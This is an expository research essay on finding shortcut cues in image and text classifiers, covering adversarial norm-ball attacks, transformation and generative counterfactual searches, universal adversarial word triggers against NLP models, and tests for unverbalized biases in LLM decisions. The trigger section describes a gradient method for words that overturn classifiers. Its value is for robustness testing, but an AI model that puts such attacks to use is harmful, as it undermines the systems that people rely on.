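A small ball excludes changes such as a different background. Suppose that the grass behind a cow has average red, green and blue values of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.15, and that sand has values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Turning the grass into sand raises the red value by 0.5, 16 times the usual maximum-norm radius of 8/255. If the grass fills half of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the change has a Euclidean length of about 15, or 30 times the usual radius of 0.5.

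A search within a fixed radius of a photo of a cow on grass may make an ordinary model respond as if the grass were sand, by reversing some fragile pattern in the grass. But it can't replace the grass with real sand. If a robust model identifies cows by the colour of the grass, the search finds nothing, because the colour is a robust feature at that radius.

Adversarial training can even make models depend more on such cues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain why with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Core features determine the right answer, and spurious features merely vary along with them. By the dual-norm rule, a perturbation of radius ε can shift the prediction by at most ε‖*w*‖_q, where *w* is the list of weights. Moayeri and colleagues prove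 that, for normally distributed data, adversarial training minimises

(1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) · σ + ε‖*w*‖_q)²

where σ² is the average squared error without an attack. The model can therefore gain by moving weight to a spurious feature, if that lowers the dual norm by enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

Whether it does depends on the norm. Suppose the model has to predict the value of one core feature, and one spurious feature always equals it in the training data. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit the training data perfectly. The table gives the largest shift that a perturbation of radius 1 can cause, first when the model uses only the core feature and then when it splits the weight between the two features to make that shift as small as possible. In the last column, the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one.

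| Norm of the attack | Core feature only | Safest weights, equal scale | Safest weights, spurious feature three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0.5 (½ core, ½ spurious) | 0.25 (¼ core, ¼ spurious) |
| Euclidean | 1 | 0.71 (½ core, ½ spurious) | 0.32 (0.1 core, 0.3 spurious) |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 (no gain from dividing) | 0.33 (0 core, ⅓ spurious) |

The sum and Euclidean norms limit the total change an attacker can make, so a model that uses more features forces the attacker to divide that change among them. The maximum norm limits the change to each feature separately, so dividing the model's weights among more features doesn't help. But if the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core feature, the same change disrupts it less, and the safest model doesn't use the core feature at all. As in the earlier example with centimetres and millimetres, the outcome depends on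 the scale of the numbers.

MNIST seems to contain such a feature. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8, and that it remains so after changes of 0.4 per pixel. Stroke count or thickness has little to do with being an 8 in general, but training a model to withstand large changes favors reliance on the bright-pixel count.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models. These were two sizes of ResNet, each trained at five radii under the Euclidean norm and five under the maximum norm. They used two datasets that paste objects onto new backgrounds. For ImageNet-9, they compared accuracy when the background came from the same class as the object with accuracy when it came from a random class. For Waterbirds, they retrained each model's last layer to tell land birds from water birds, on pictures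 in which 95% of the birds had the matching background. They compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds.

| Dataset | Euclidean models with a larger gap than an ordinary model | Maximum-norm models with a larger gap than an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The largest radius had the clearest effect. On ImageNet-9, a ResNet-50 trained at a Euclidean radius of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The comparison is not ideal, because the first model is also much less accurate on normal ImageNet photographs (56.1% against 75.8%). But the adversarially trained models also did worse than their lower general accuracy would predict on photographs taken in people's homes, where objects appear in unusual settings and positions.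 Their accuracy did not fall below that prediction on images with blur or noise, which affect object and background alike.

The evidence is good for the Euclidean norm and mixed for the maximum norm. In a larger network, maximum-norm training sometimes reduced reliance on backgrounds, which the theory doesn't explain. The theory also treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, but an object's colour, for example, can't be separated from its shape that way.

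Another of their experiments is more worrying for anyone who uses a norm-ball search to compare models. They gave most CIFAR-10 photographs in five classes a red tint and most of those in the other five a green tint, then trained models in the ordinary way. The more closely the tint matched the class, the more accurate the models were under attack on new photographs tinted the same way. A closer match improved accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it improved accuracy without an attack. A tester who ranked these models by their robustness in the ball would have preferred those trained on data with the strongest shortcut.

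Adversarial training also doesn't directly constrain how a model treats inputs outside the ball. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of their four robust models disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each model agreed with people about half the time. Exactly one of the two models matches any given choice, so the average had to be 50%, and the result shows only that none of the four did clearly better than the others. The results for 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, are stronger evidence. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's robustness and its agreement with people.

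### Similar in what respect?

Nelson Goodman made the general argument in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), using the example of luggage at an airport. A bystander might compare the pieces by shape and colour, but a pilot cares about their weight, and a passenger about their owner and destination. Which two pieces are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Goodman concluded that calling two things similar conveys very little until someone specifies in what respect, and that the word "similar" adds nothing once they have.

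Counting shared properties doesn't help us choose a distance. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that if every property counts equally, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. He called this the ugly duckling theorem.

Take three photographs, of a cow on grass, a cow on sand and a camel on sand. For this purpose, a property is anything that is true of some of the photographs and not of the others, or of all or none of them. Three photographs form 2³ = 8 possible sets, so there are eight properties, and every pair shares exactly two of them:

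| Pair | Shared properties |
|---|---|
| Cow on grass, cow on sand | Shows a cow; is one of the three photographs |
| Cow on sand, camel on sand | Shows sand; is one of the three photographs |
| Cow on grass, camel on sand | Shows an animal on its usual ground; is one of the three photographs |

Each pair of photographs also differs on exactly four properties, so no pair is closer than any other. With *n* things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

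"Shows an animal on its usual ground" may be a contrived property that should count less than "shows a cow", but that judgment gives the properties different weights, which don't come from counting them. The theorem doesn't imply that all weightings are equally good. If the task is to name the animal, "shows a cow" clearly matters more than "shows sand". The weights have to come from the task, and a tester who already knew all of them would have little left to search for.

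A norm is one such weighting. Borji notes that it treats all pixels the same, although those along an object's outline matter more to people than most others. Equal weights make a grass background count for far more than a cow's ear because the grass fills more of the picture.

### Better distances

One response is to learn the weights from data. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, searched within a distance called LPIPS, which compares how a neural network processes two pictures. It passes both through the network, rescales the activations in each layer and takes the Euclidean distance between the results:

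*d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ‖φ(*x*₁) − φ(*x*₂)‖₂

where φ(*x*) is the list of rescaled activations. To check this distance against human vision, they showed people an original and an altered picture for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. That is a strong result for types of attack, but it is weaker evidence about individual pictures.

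The learned distance, LPIPS, also covers more kinds of change. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues tested models against five attacks, including small warps and changes of colour, and counted a picture as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all five. A model trained on perturbations within the LPIPS limit scored 32.5%, although it had trained on none of the five attacks. Models trained with Euclidean and maximum-norm limits scored 12.3% and 0.5%, respectively. Under the strongest LPIPS attack, the best model's accuracy was only 2.4%. LPIPS is therefore attractive for testing, because searching within its limit finds failures that narrower searches miss.

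The distance is less trustworthy because a neural network computes it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which attacks fooled distances of this kind. A search that uses one as its limit could therefore return a picture that has visibly changed even though the measured distance is small.

Even with a perfect model of human perception, a search limited to changes people can't see could not try a new background, because people notice when grass turns into sand. Laidlaw and colleagues aimed for imperceptible changes, and they acknowledge that some visible changes, such as adding a sticker to a scene, also leave the right answer unchanged. A perceptual distance therefore makes it safer to assume that the right answer stays the same, but it excludes many of the shortcuts that testers most want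 to find.

Muthukumar and colleagues propose measuring a perturbation by its direction as well as its size. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the right answer. The threat of a perturbation δ at an input *x* is

threat(*x*, δ) = max over unsafe directions *u* of max(δ · *u*, 0) / *g*(*x*, *u*)

where *u* has length 1 and *g*(*x*, *u*) is how far one can move along *u* before the right answer changes. Suppose there is only one unsafe direction, and the right answer changes after 5 units. A perturbation of 6 units in that direction has a threat of 1.2. A perturbation of 6 units at right angles to it, or in the opposite direction, has a threat of 0. A search could therefore allow large changes in harmless directions while keeping the threat below 1.

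Muthukumar and colleagues prove that a perfectly correct classifier never changes its answer within this limit, so a model can keep its answer there without ignoring a change that matters. But calculating the measure exactly requires the right answer for every possible input. Their practical version uses labelled training photographs instead. For each photograph, it takes 50 examples from every other class, treats the direction towards each one as unsafe, and sets *g* to half the distance to that example. On ImageNet, this version gave high threats to changes that turn one class into another and low threats to many kinds of heavy blur and noise, which the maximum norm counts as very large changes.

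The measure's reliance on training photographs is a problem when searching for shortcuts. If the cows in the training data stand on grass and the camels on sand, the direction from a cow photograph to a camel photograph includes the change from grass to sand. Putting the cow on sand would expose the shortcut, but it also moves the picture partly in an unsafe direction, so the measure may rule it out. In one example from Muthukumar and colleagues, changing only the background produces a threat of 1.4, which is over the limit.

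One version of the threat measure counts only the pixels of the main object, which a separate model outlines automatically. Changes to the background then have a threat of 0, so a search could make them freely. But to choose this version, the tester must already have decided that the background is irrelevant to the right answer.

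## Searching over transformations and generated images

A tester who wants to try a new background, a new camera angle or bad weather needs a search space that isn't limited by pixel distance. One option is to write a formula for each kind of change, such as rotation or fog, and search over its settings. Another is to train a generative model, a network that produces realistic images, and search its outputs.

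### Searching the settings of a transformation

Let *T*(*x*, θ) be the picture *x* after a transformation with settings θ. The search looks for

the θ that maximises *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*T*(*x*, θ)))

For rotation, θ is a single angle. Rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, in whole degrees, combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, give 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 versions of a picture, and a computer can try them all. Trying every combination gets harder with more settings, since six settings with 20 values each give 64 million combinations. If the output changes smoothly with the settings, the search can instead follow the gradient with respect to the settings, as PGD does with respect to the pixels.

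Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built four families of this kind:

- **Fog.** A standard graphics algorithm draws the fog, and the search chooses the algorithm's parameters.
- **Snow.** The search chooses the intensity and direction of the flakes.
- **Gabor noise.** The search chooses the orientation and other properties of a striped texture laid over the picture.
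- **JPEG.** The search changes the frequency values in which the JPEG format stores a picture.

They also improved an existing family of elastic transformations, which warp the picture. Each one gives the pixel at (*i*, *j*) the value originally at (*i*, *j*) + *V*(*i*, *j*), where *V* is a smooth field of small displacements.

Random settings of the new families barely affected the classifiers, while optimised settings produced confident errors. In the snow family, the flakes became fainter during the search, yet they caused more errors than heavy random snow. Someone writing a snow test by hand would probably have made the snow heavier.

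### Robustness to families left out of training

Kang and colleagues tested whether robustness to one family predicts robustness to the others. If it did, a tester could search a few families and trust the result for the rest. The study used a 100-class subset of ImageNet and 48 models, each adversarially trained against one of eight families: the three norm balls, the elastic family and the four new ones.

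The strength of fog and the strength of a warp have no common unit, so Kang and colleagues scored each model relative to what training on that family could achieve:

score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that family, at the same strengths)

If a model averages 30% across the six strengths and models trained on the family itself average 60%, the score is 50. The range of strengths matters because one model trained under the Euclidean norm seemed to withstand weak warps well but failed on stronger ones.

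The last column of the table averages the scores for six families that none of these models had trained on: the sum norm, elastic warps, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Maximum-norm score | Euclidean score | Average, six other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| Maximum norm, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| Maximum norm, size 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
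| Maximum norm, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean, size 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| Both, sizes 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Up to size 4, training under the maximum norm also helped against the other families. Increasing the size from 4 to 16 raised the maximum-norm score by 17 points but lowered the average for the other families by about 5. A tester who ranked these models by their maximum-norm score would have preferred the one that did worse against nearly all the other families. Training under both norms took twice the computing power of Euclidean training and raised the average by only 0.2. The Euclidean result may slightly overstate how well that method works against other families, because one of the six is the sum norm, which is closely related to the Euclidean norm.

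A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, starts from the same concern, that developers rarely know every attack or corruption their system will face. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, a summary of the enlarged benchmark, reports that this version introduces eighteen new attacks and identifies a range of defences that improve robustness to unforeseen ones. These defences can narrow the gap, but the enlarged benchmark still tests only the attack families on its list.

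Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, show what it would take to draw conclusions about changes outside the list. Let *S* be the search space used in training and *T* a larger one that contains it. A model's worst-case loss over *T* is at least as high as over *S*, and the question is how much higher. Dai and colleagues split the model into a part *h* that computes internal features and a final classifier, and define the variation of *h* over *T* as

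*V*(*h*, *T*) = average over inputs *x* of the largest ‖*h*(*x*₁) − *h*(*x*₂)‖ for *x*₁ and *x*₂ in *T*(*x*)

They prove that the extra loss is at most a constant times *V*(*h*, *T*), where the constant depends on how quickly the loss and the final classifier can change. But calculating *V*(*h*, *T*) requires knowing *T*, so Dai and colleagues assume a function that relates variation over *S* to variation over *T*.

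That assumption can fail badly. Suppose a model's only internal feature is the average redness of the picture. Rotating the picture by quarter turns doesn't change this feature, so the variation over those rotations is zero. Recolouring the picture can change the feature as much as the formula allows, but no amount of testing with rotations would reveal this.

Fog is on the list of transformations because somebody suspected it would cause errors. The search finds the most damaging fog, which a hand-picked test would not, but none of these families of transformations can replace the grass behind a cow with sand. They also can't show an object from behind, because a photograph doesn't record the object's back. Showing it requires a three-dimensional model of the object, or a network that has learned from other pictures what such objects look like from other angles.

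### Searching inside a generative model

Many generative models can represent a picture as a code, a list of numbers that a decoder turns back into roughly the same picture. The set of all codes is the model's latent space. A search for a counterfactual image typically runs as follows:

1. Encode the picture *x* as a code *z*.
2. Calculate how the classifier's output on the decoded picture would change with each number in the code, and take a small step towards a different answer.
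3. Repeat until the answer changes, with a penalty for moving far from *z*.
4. Decode the new code and show people the two pictures side by side.
5. Ask them what changed.

Written as a formula, with *G* for the decoder and *t* for the target answer, the search looks for the code *z*′ that minimises

*L*(*f*(*G*(*z*′)), *t*) + λ‖*z*′ − *z*‖

Searching over generated images still involves a distance, but it is measured between the images' latent codes. Turning grass into sand changes the pixels greatly, but it may be a short move in the latent space if the generator has learned from many pictures of both.

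The fifth step needs an oracle to judge the changed image. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, call a counterfactual true if it changes a feature that determines the correct class, and false if it changes only a confounding feature. A teacher, ideally a human expert, distinguishes the two by labeling the new image. If the teacher agrees that the class has changed, the classifier responded to a relevant feature, but if the teacher keeps the original label, the search has found a shortcut.

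Delzer and Bender generated counterfactuals for a smile classifier after adding a watermark to every portrait and making it bolder on most of the smiling ones. One counterfactual changed the person's mouth into a smile, while another left the mouth as it was and made the watermark more opaque. The search needs no prior information about the watermark, but someone has to notice the change in the result.

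Hackstein and Bender also give a reason to expect shortcuts that nobody could list in advance. Suppose a rare class has *n* training examples, and an irrelevant property occurs in half of all pictures. The chance that all *n* examples have the property or all lack it is 2¹⁻ⁿ. With ten examples that is 1 in 512, so among 1,000 independent properties like this, about two would match the class perfectly by chance. Having many examples from the other class would expose most of these coincidences, but would help less with a property that rarely occurs in that class, such as a copyright tag.

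### A cue found in photographs of railway cars

Counterfactual images are hard to interpret when several things change at once. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* for a blond-hair classifier trained on portraits in which blond hair often appears with heavy makeup and a female face. Some fast methods move an image's latent code straight towards the classifier's decision boundary, which can change the hair, makeup and apparent gender together.

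For example, suppose the classifier's score for "blond" is 2 × hair + makeup + gender, and a picture that scores −3 needs to reach 0. The smallest combined change alters hair by 1 and the other two by 0.5 each, so a viewer can't tell how much each one mattered. Bender and colleagues instead change one property at a time, up to the limit of what occurs in the data. If that limit is 2 units, changing hair alone is enough, since it needs only 1.5 units. Makeup or gender alone would need 3 units, which is over the limit, but either would be enough on a picture that starts at −1.

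To get separate properties without naming them first, Bender and colleagues used a public sparse autoencoder, which had learned 6,144 directions in the internal representation of the image model CLIP. Their edit is

*z*′ = *z* + δ*v*

where *v* is one direction and δ is how far to move along it. A decoder then turns *z*′ into a picture. The method needs no gradients and is up to 2,000 times faster than earlier ones, which makes it practical to try many directions.

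They applied it to a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs. They fitted a lightweight linear copy of the classifier in CLIP's representation, then ranked directions in that representation by how many edited images flipped the original classifier's answer. They counted a flip only if the edit had also changed the intended property. The direction most active in these photographs was "trains", which is irrelevant to telling the two kinds of car apart. Ranking by flips gave more useful results. A direction that an automatic tool had labelled "bin" ranked ahead of "tracks", which had 40 confirmed flips, and graffiti.

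Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported graffiti as a spurious feature for freight cars, so finding it again is some evidence that the method works. The tracks cue was new. Two of the automatic labels would have misled a tester who didn't also look at the pictures. "Bin" changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate cue, and "tracks" meant a central view down a receding track rather than rails in general.

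Retraining the classifier with counterfactuals for the tracks cue raised its average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2% across pictures of both classes with and without that view. This removed about a fifth of its errors, so the cue had reduced accuracy, but only slightly. The result covers only one pair of classes, and the search would have missed any cue that does not correspond to one of the 6,144 directions.

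### Flipping the view of a chest X-ray

A tester can also train a generator to control properties that the dataset already labels, instead of searching for unnamed directions. Xing, Rasal and colleagues did this in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) for view, sex, age and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The view is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body, usually back to front for patients who can stand and often front to back for those too ill to stand.

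They chose training images so that the view predicted effusion, which gave classifiers a shortcut, and they varied the strength of this link across ten levels. At the weakest level, 17.9% of back-to-front images and 9.9% of front-to-back images showed effusion, compared with 81.0% and 0.6% at the strongest. At each level, they trained classifiers to detect effusion, used the generator to convert every test image to the other view, and counted how often the classifier's answer changed.

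The share of changed answers rose from 11% at the lowest level to 47% at the highest. Ordinary alterations, such as mirroring the image or adjusting its brightness, had roughly the same effect at all ten levels, so the rise doesn't reflect a general sensitivity to edited images. Even the lowest level left some link between view and effusion, so the 11% is not a clean baseline.

Xing and colleagues also measured accuracy on real images by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random image with effusion a higher score than a random image without it. AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.72 as the bias grew across the ten levels. A tester would have noticed that some classifiers were worse, but could not have told from these figures that the view was the reason.

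The trend is more reliable than the exact rates. In a second experiment at the highest level, untreated classifiers changed their answer in 59% of cases, with a standard deviation of 20 points between training runs. The edits were also imperfect. In a comparison of generators, the paper's generator changed the view as intended in 99.6% of images but, according to a separate classifier, preserved the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Some of the remaining 27.4% must be that classifier's mistakes, but in others the generator probably added or removed fluid, so a changed answer would have been correct. Faults like these would probably have raised the rate at every level, so they don't easily explain an increase from 11% to 47%.

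It is uncertain how often a generator makes the intended edit. Xing and colleagues used six public classifiers to check images in which a generator was supposed to add or remove effusion. The estimated success rate for the same images ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, depending on the classifier. All six classifiers ranked the competing generators in nearly the same order, so such checks are better for comparing generators than for measuring how often one succeeds.

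The method can control only recorded properties. To remove medical devices, Xing and colleagues had to switch to a dataset with device labels, and even there removal succeeded only 72.9% of the time. The generator should also keep the labelled properties separate from everything else in the image, but its code for "everything else" still predicted the view with an AUC of 0.967, where 0.5 is chance. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the labelled properties and the image, which nobody can check from the images and labels alone.

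Flipping the view is therefore closer to a hand-picked test than to an open search. Unlike older tests, it works without a set of unbiased test images, which hospitals often lack.

At the strongest bias, adding the flipped images to the training data lowered the share of changed answers from 59% to 11.5%, while duplicating under-represented cases lowered it only to 47%. Xing and colleagues used different generators for training and testing. Otherwise the classifier might have learned to give the same answer before and after one generator's edits without becoming less dependent on the view.

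### Whether the search finds a cue without its name

Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study is an indirect test of open-ended search. They trained classifiers on nine datasets, made up of one set of follicle pictures and two versions each of four other kinds of picture. The follicle dataset already contained a natural shortcut, and they arranged a strong one in each of the other eight. In one version, the cue matched the label in 98% of pictures in both classes, and in the other it matched that often in only one class. They then compared five ways of repairing the classifiers.

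One of the five methods, counterfactual knowledge distillation, generated four counterfactual images per picture. A second model, trained on unbiased data, served as the teacher. When the teacher gave a counterfactual image the original picture's label, the method added that image to the training set with that label. The other four methods were given the true value of the cue for each picture, but this one received no information about the cue, so it could work only if its search changed the cue often enough.

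Each figure is an accuracy averaged over four groups (the two classes, each with and without the cue). In cells with two figures, the first is for the version in which the cue predicts both classes.

| Task (shortcut) | Unrepaired | Best of the four other methods | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 / 68.1% | 79.6 / 92.4% | 94.5 / 91.5% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3 / 59.4% | 68.7 / 80.5% | 79.6 / 86.6% |
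| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 / 76.2% | 74.5 / 78.6% | 79.1 / 87.2% |
| Cancer in tissue slides (colour cast from the hospital) | 55.3 / 75.4% | 81.3 / 81.8% | 78.7 / 75.4% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles (follicle size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

The counterfactual method improved the classifier on eight of the nine datasets and was the best method on six. This is fairly good evidence that the search can find a cue that nobody specified in advance. But the comparison measures repair, which can succeed without anyone looking at the images or understanding the cue. It also used an unbiased model as the teacher, and a tester who already had such a model would have little need to repair a biased one. Bender helped to develop the counterfactual method, so the comparison is not fully independent.

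Delzer and Bender also tried to find the cues automatically with another tool, SpRAy, which groups images by the regions that most influenced the classifier. On four of the nine datasets, it produced no usable grouping by the intended cue. It sometimes grouped images by properties they had not planned instead. In one set of tissue slides, this was a black bar that happened to appear only in healthy samples, and in the blond-hair portraits it was background colour. Even researchers who build a dataset around one known shortcut can accidentally introduce others. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the unplanned cues, so they couldn't measure how much the classifiers relied on them.

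### Cues that a generator leaves out

A generator learns which properties go together from its own training pictures. If almost every cow in those pictures stands on grass and almost every camel on sand, the generator may change the ground whenever it changes the animal. The new picture does show a camel, so the teacher also labels it a camel, and the counterfactual counts as true. But the classifier may have responded only to the sand, in which case the search would miss the shortcut it was meant to find. Delzer and Bender trained their generator on the same biased pictures as the classifier, so their method ran this risk, although the results suggest that it often separated the cue anyway.

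Other cues are lost when the image is first encoded. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their generator can't recover details its encoder discards, which might include a faint texture left by a particular scanner. A simple check is to decode the unedited code and see whether the classifier gives the same answer with similar confidence. If it doesn't, the classifier depends on something the generator can't reproduce, and no search in the latent space will show what it is.

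This matters especially for the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues identified, because counterfactual image methods are designed to avoid changes that look like noise. The method in Delzer and Bender's study computes its steps from a smoothed copy of the classifier, because a realistic picture can still contain a tiny change that flips the original classifier's prediction for no visible reason. Smoothing makes the results easier to interpret but steers the search away from predictive patterns that people can't see. A norm-ball search can find those patterns, so a tester has reason to run both kinds of search.

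Even when the right change appears in an image, somebody has to recognise it. The counterfactual method achieved nothing on one version of the tissue slides, and Delzer and Bender looked through the images to find out why. The images seemed realistic, and the cell structure had changed in some and mainly the colour in others. Delzer and Bender had no training in pathology and could not tell which changes were wrong.

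## Searching over cues proposed by a language model

A search over pixels or latent codes returns an altered picture, and someone then has to work out what changed. In text, a search can instead try whole words or written descriptions, so each candidate has a name before it is tested. Recent methods ask a language model to propose the candidates, while an older method searched the vocabulary.

### Single words that overturn a classifier

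Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a word that would push a model towards a chosen wrong answer when placed in front of any input. They wanted the trigger *t* that minimises

average over inputs *x* of *L*(*ỹ*, *f*(*t*; *x*))

where *ỹ* is the chosen wrong answer and *t*; *x* is the input with the trigger in front.

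PGD can't do this directly, because a word can't change by a small amount. But the model turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. The search uses that gradient to shortlist replacements:

1. Put "the" in front of every input in a batch.
2. Calculate *g*, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's embedding *e*.
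3. For every word in the vocabulary, with embedding *e*′, estimate the effect of swapping it in as (*e*′ − *e*) · *g*.
4. Try the words with the lowest estimates and keep the one that really gives the lowest loss. Repeat with new batches.

On SNLI, Wallace and colleagues put one word in front of each hypothesis. "Nobody" cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 0.03%, and that of a model they had not used in the search from 90.9% to 0.5%. "Never", "sad", "scared" and "championship" each cut accuracy to below 2% on all three of their models. Accuracy on contradiction pairs fell much less, by 8 to 19 points on average.

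If adding a word changes a model's prediction on almost every input, that suggests the model has learned a general rule. In inference datasets, a negation in the hypothesis often goes with contradiction, and a model that has learned this will predict contradiction when the hypothesis contains "nobody", whatever the rest of the sentence means. Wallace and colleagues conclude that their triggers match flaws already known in SNLI. The search therefore mainly confirmed a suspected cue, although few people would have thought of testing "championship".

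The near-zero accuracies overstate how often the models are wrong, because a hypothesis that begins with a stray "nobody" may no longer follow from the premise. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024), inserting "nobody" moved entailment pairs to a single wrong answer with a score of 0.96, while inserting a random control word, "diners", moved them to a different wrong answer with a score of 0.47. Part of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from inserting any word at all.

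The designers also had to restrict the search. For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues banned a list of sentiment words, since the search could otherwise return "amazing", from which they would learn nothing. With the ban, it found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. When Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) reran the method in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, it returned "sucks lifeless lifeless", which lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 8.6% but shows only that the model relies on sentiment words. Trying random words lowered accuracy almost as far, to 11.3%, so the gradient matters much less here than it does with pixels.

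No single word carries a cue such as formality or the relative length of two sentences. To test such cues, a search needs candidates written as descriptions.

### Asking a language model what to test

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for properties that affect a language model's decisions but rarely appear among the reasons it gives. They call these unverbalized biases, using "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair. Their method has seven steps:

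1. They grouped the inputs for a task into ten clusters and took three inputs from each.
2. They showed these 30 inputs to a language model, the proposer, and asked what might sway a decision. It did not see the answers of the model under test. For each concept, it wrote one instruction for adding the concept to an input and one for removing it.
3. A second language model followed the instructions and wrote two versions of each test input.
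4. A third rated up to 100 of these pairs for each concept. If more than a quarter seemed to differ in some unrelated way, the researchers dropped the concept.
5. They had the model under test decide on both versions and counted the inputs on which its decision flipped.
6. They dropped concepts that the model often gave as a reason, with a limit of 30% of its answers.
7. They tested whether the flips went mostly one way, starting with 200 inputs and doubling the number until the evidence was strong, the case looked hopeless or the inputs ran out.

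The search covered seven models from 2025 and three tasks: choosing whom to interview from 1,336 résumés, and deciding on 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. It reported 52 effects, counting each model and each wording of a concept separately.

Most concerned gender or ethnicity. Karvonen and Marks had already found such effects by hand on the same résumés, so these results mainly show that the method works. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minority groups. In hiring, the typical effect was 3 to 5 percentage points. The less expected cues were about language:

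| Cue | Task | Rise in acceptance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | 4.0 (QwQ-32B) |
| Correct English | Loans | 3.5 (Gemma 3 12B), 4.8 (Gemma 3 27B), 2.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Formal writing | Loans | 3.3 (Gemma 3 12B), 4.4 (Gemma 3 27B) |

In one pair, an applicant with an income of $197,930 and a good credit score wanted a loan for a holiday. Gemma 3 27B rejected the version that included "I've been pretty good about handling my money" and called the holiday a red flag. It approved the formal version, which had the same figures, and called the risk very low. Someone who read only the rejection would have thought the holiday was the problem.

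The name given to a cue may be wrong. Spanish fluency could matter as a skill or as a hint about ethnicity, so Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the hiring test with other languages on four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points. The effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to +2.0 points, and Mandarin raised acceptance by 5.5 points on one model but by only 0 to 2.5 on the others. This fits the ethnic explanation better than a general preference for multilingual applicants. But with only 200 pairs per test, none of these effects remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The four models also didn't include QwQ-32B, which had shown the original effect.

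The sixth step removes cues that the model often mentions. This suits researchers checking whether a model's stated reasons are complete, but a tester looking for every shortcut should leave the filter out. In hiring, correct English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than anything in the table, but the search filtered it out because the tested model mentioned it in 79% of its answers. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary answers on university applications, so the search dropped race for Grok without testing its effect.

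### Why the two versions have to stay paired

One flipped decision is weak evidence because these models generate text partly at random, so the same application can get different answers on different runs. Counting flips in both directions accounts for this randomness, because random flips should go each way about equally often.

Suppose a model accepts 600 of 1,000 résumés that mention Spanish and 560 of the same 1,000 without it. If these were two separate groups of applicants, a difference of 4 points would not be convincing. A gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if Spanish made no difference. But most of the uncertainty comes from differences between applicants, and here the applicants are the same. If the decision flipped on 100 résumés, 70 in favour of Spanish and 30 against, McNemar's test compares just those two numbers:

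*z* = (70 − 30)/√(70 + 30) = 4

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 6 times in 100,000. The other 900 résumés got the same decision for both versions, so they don't show which version the model favors.

This explains why only 35 of the 52 reported effects (67%) have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, although all of them passed a much stricter test. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with a formula for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing. For Spanish fluency, they report an interval from 0.3 to 7.7 points. Their p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁷ implies roughly 85 flips among 1,175 pairs, about 66 for Spanish and 19 against, and an interval based on those flips runs from about 2.5 to 5.5 points. The 67% figure therefore probably makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

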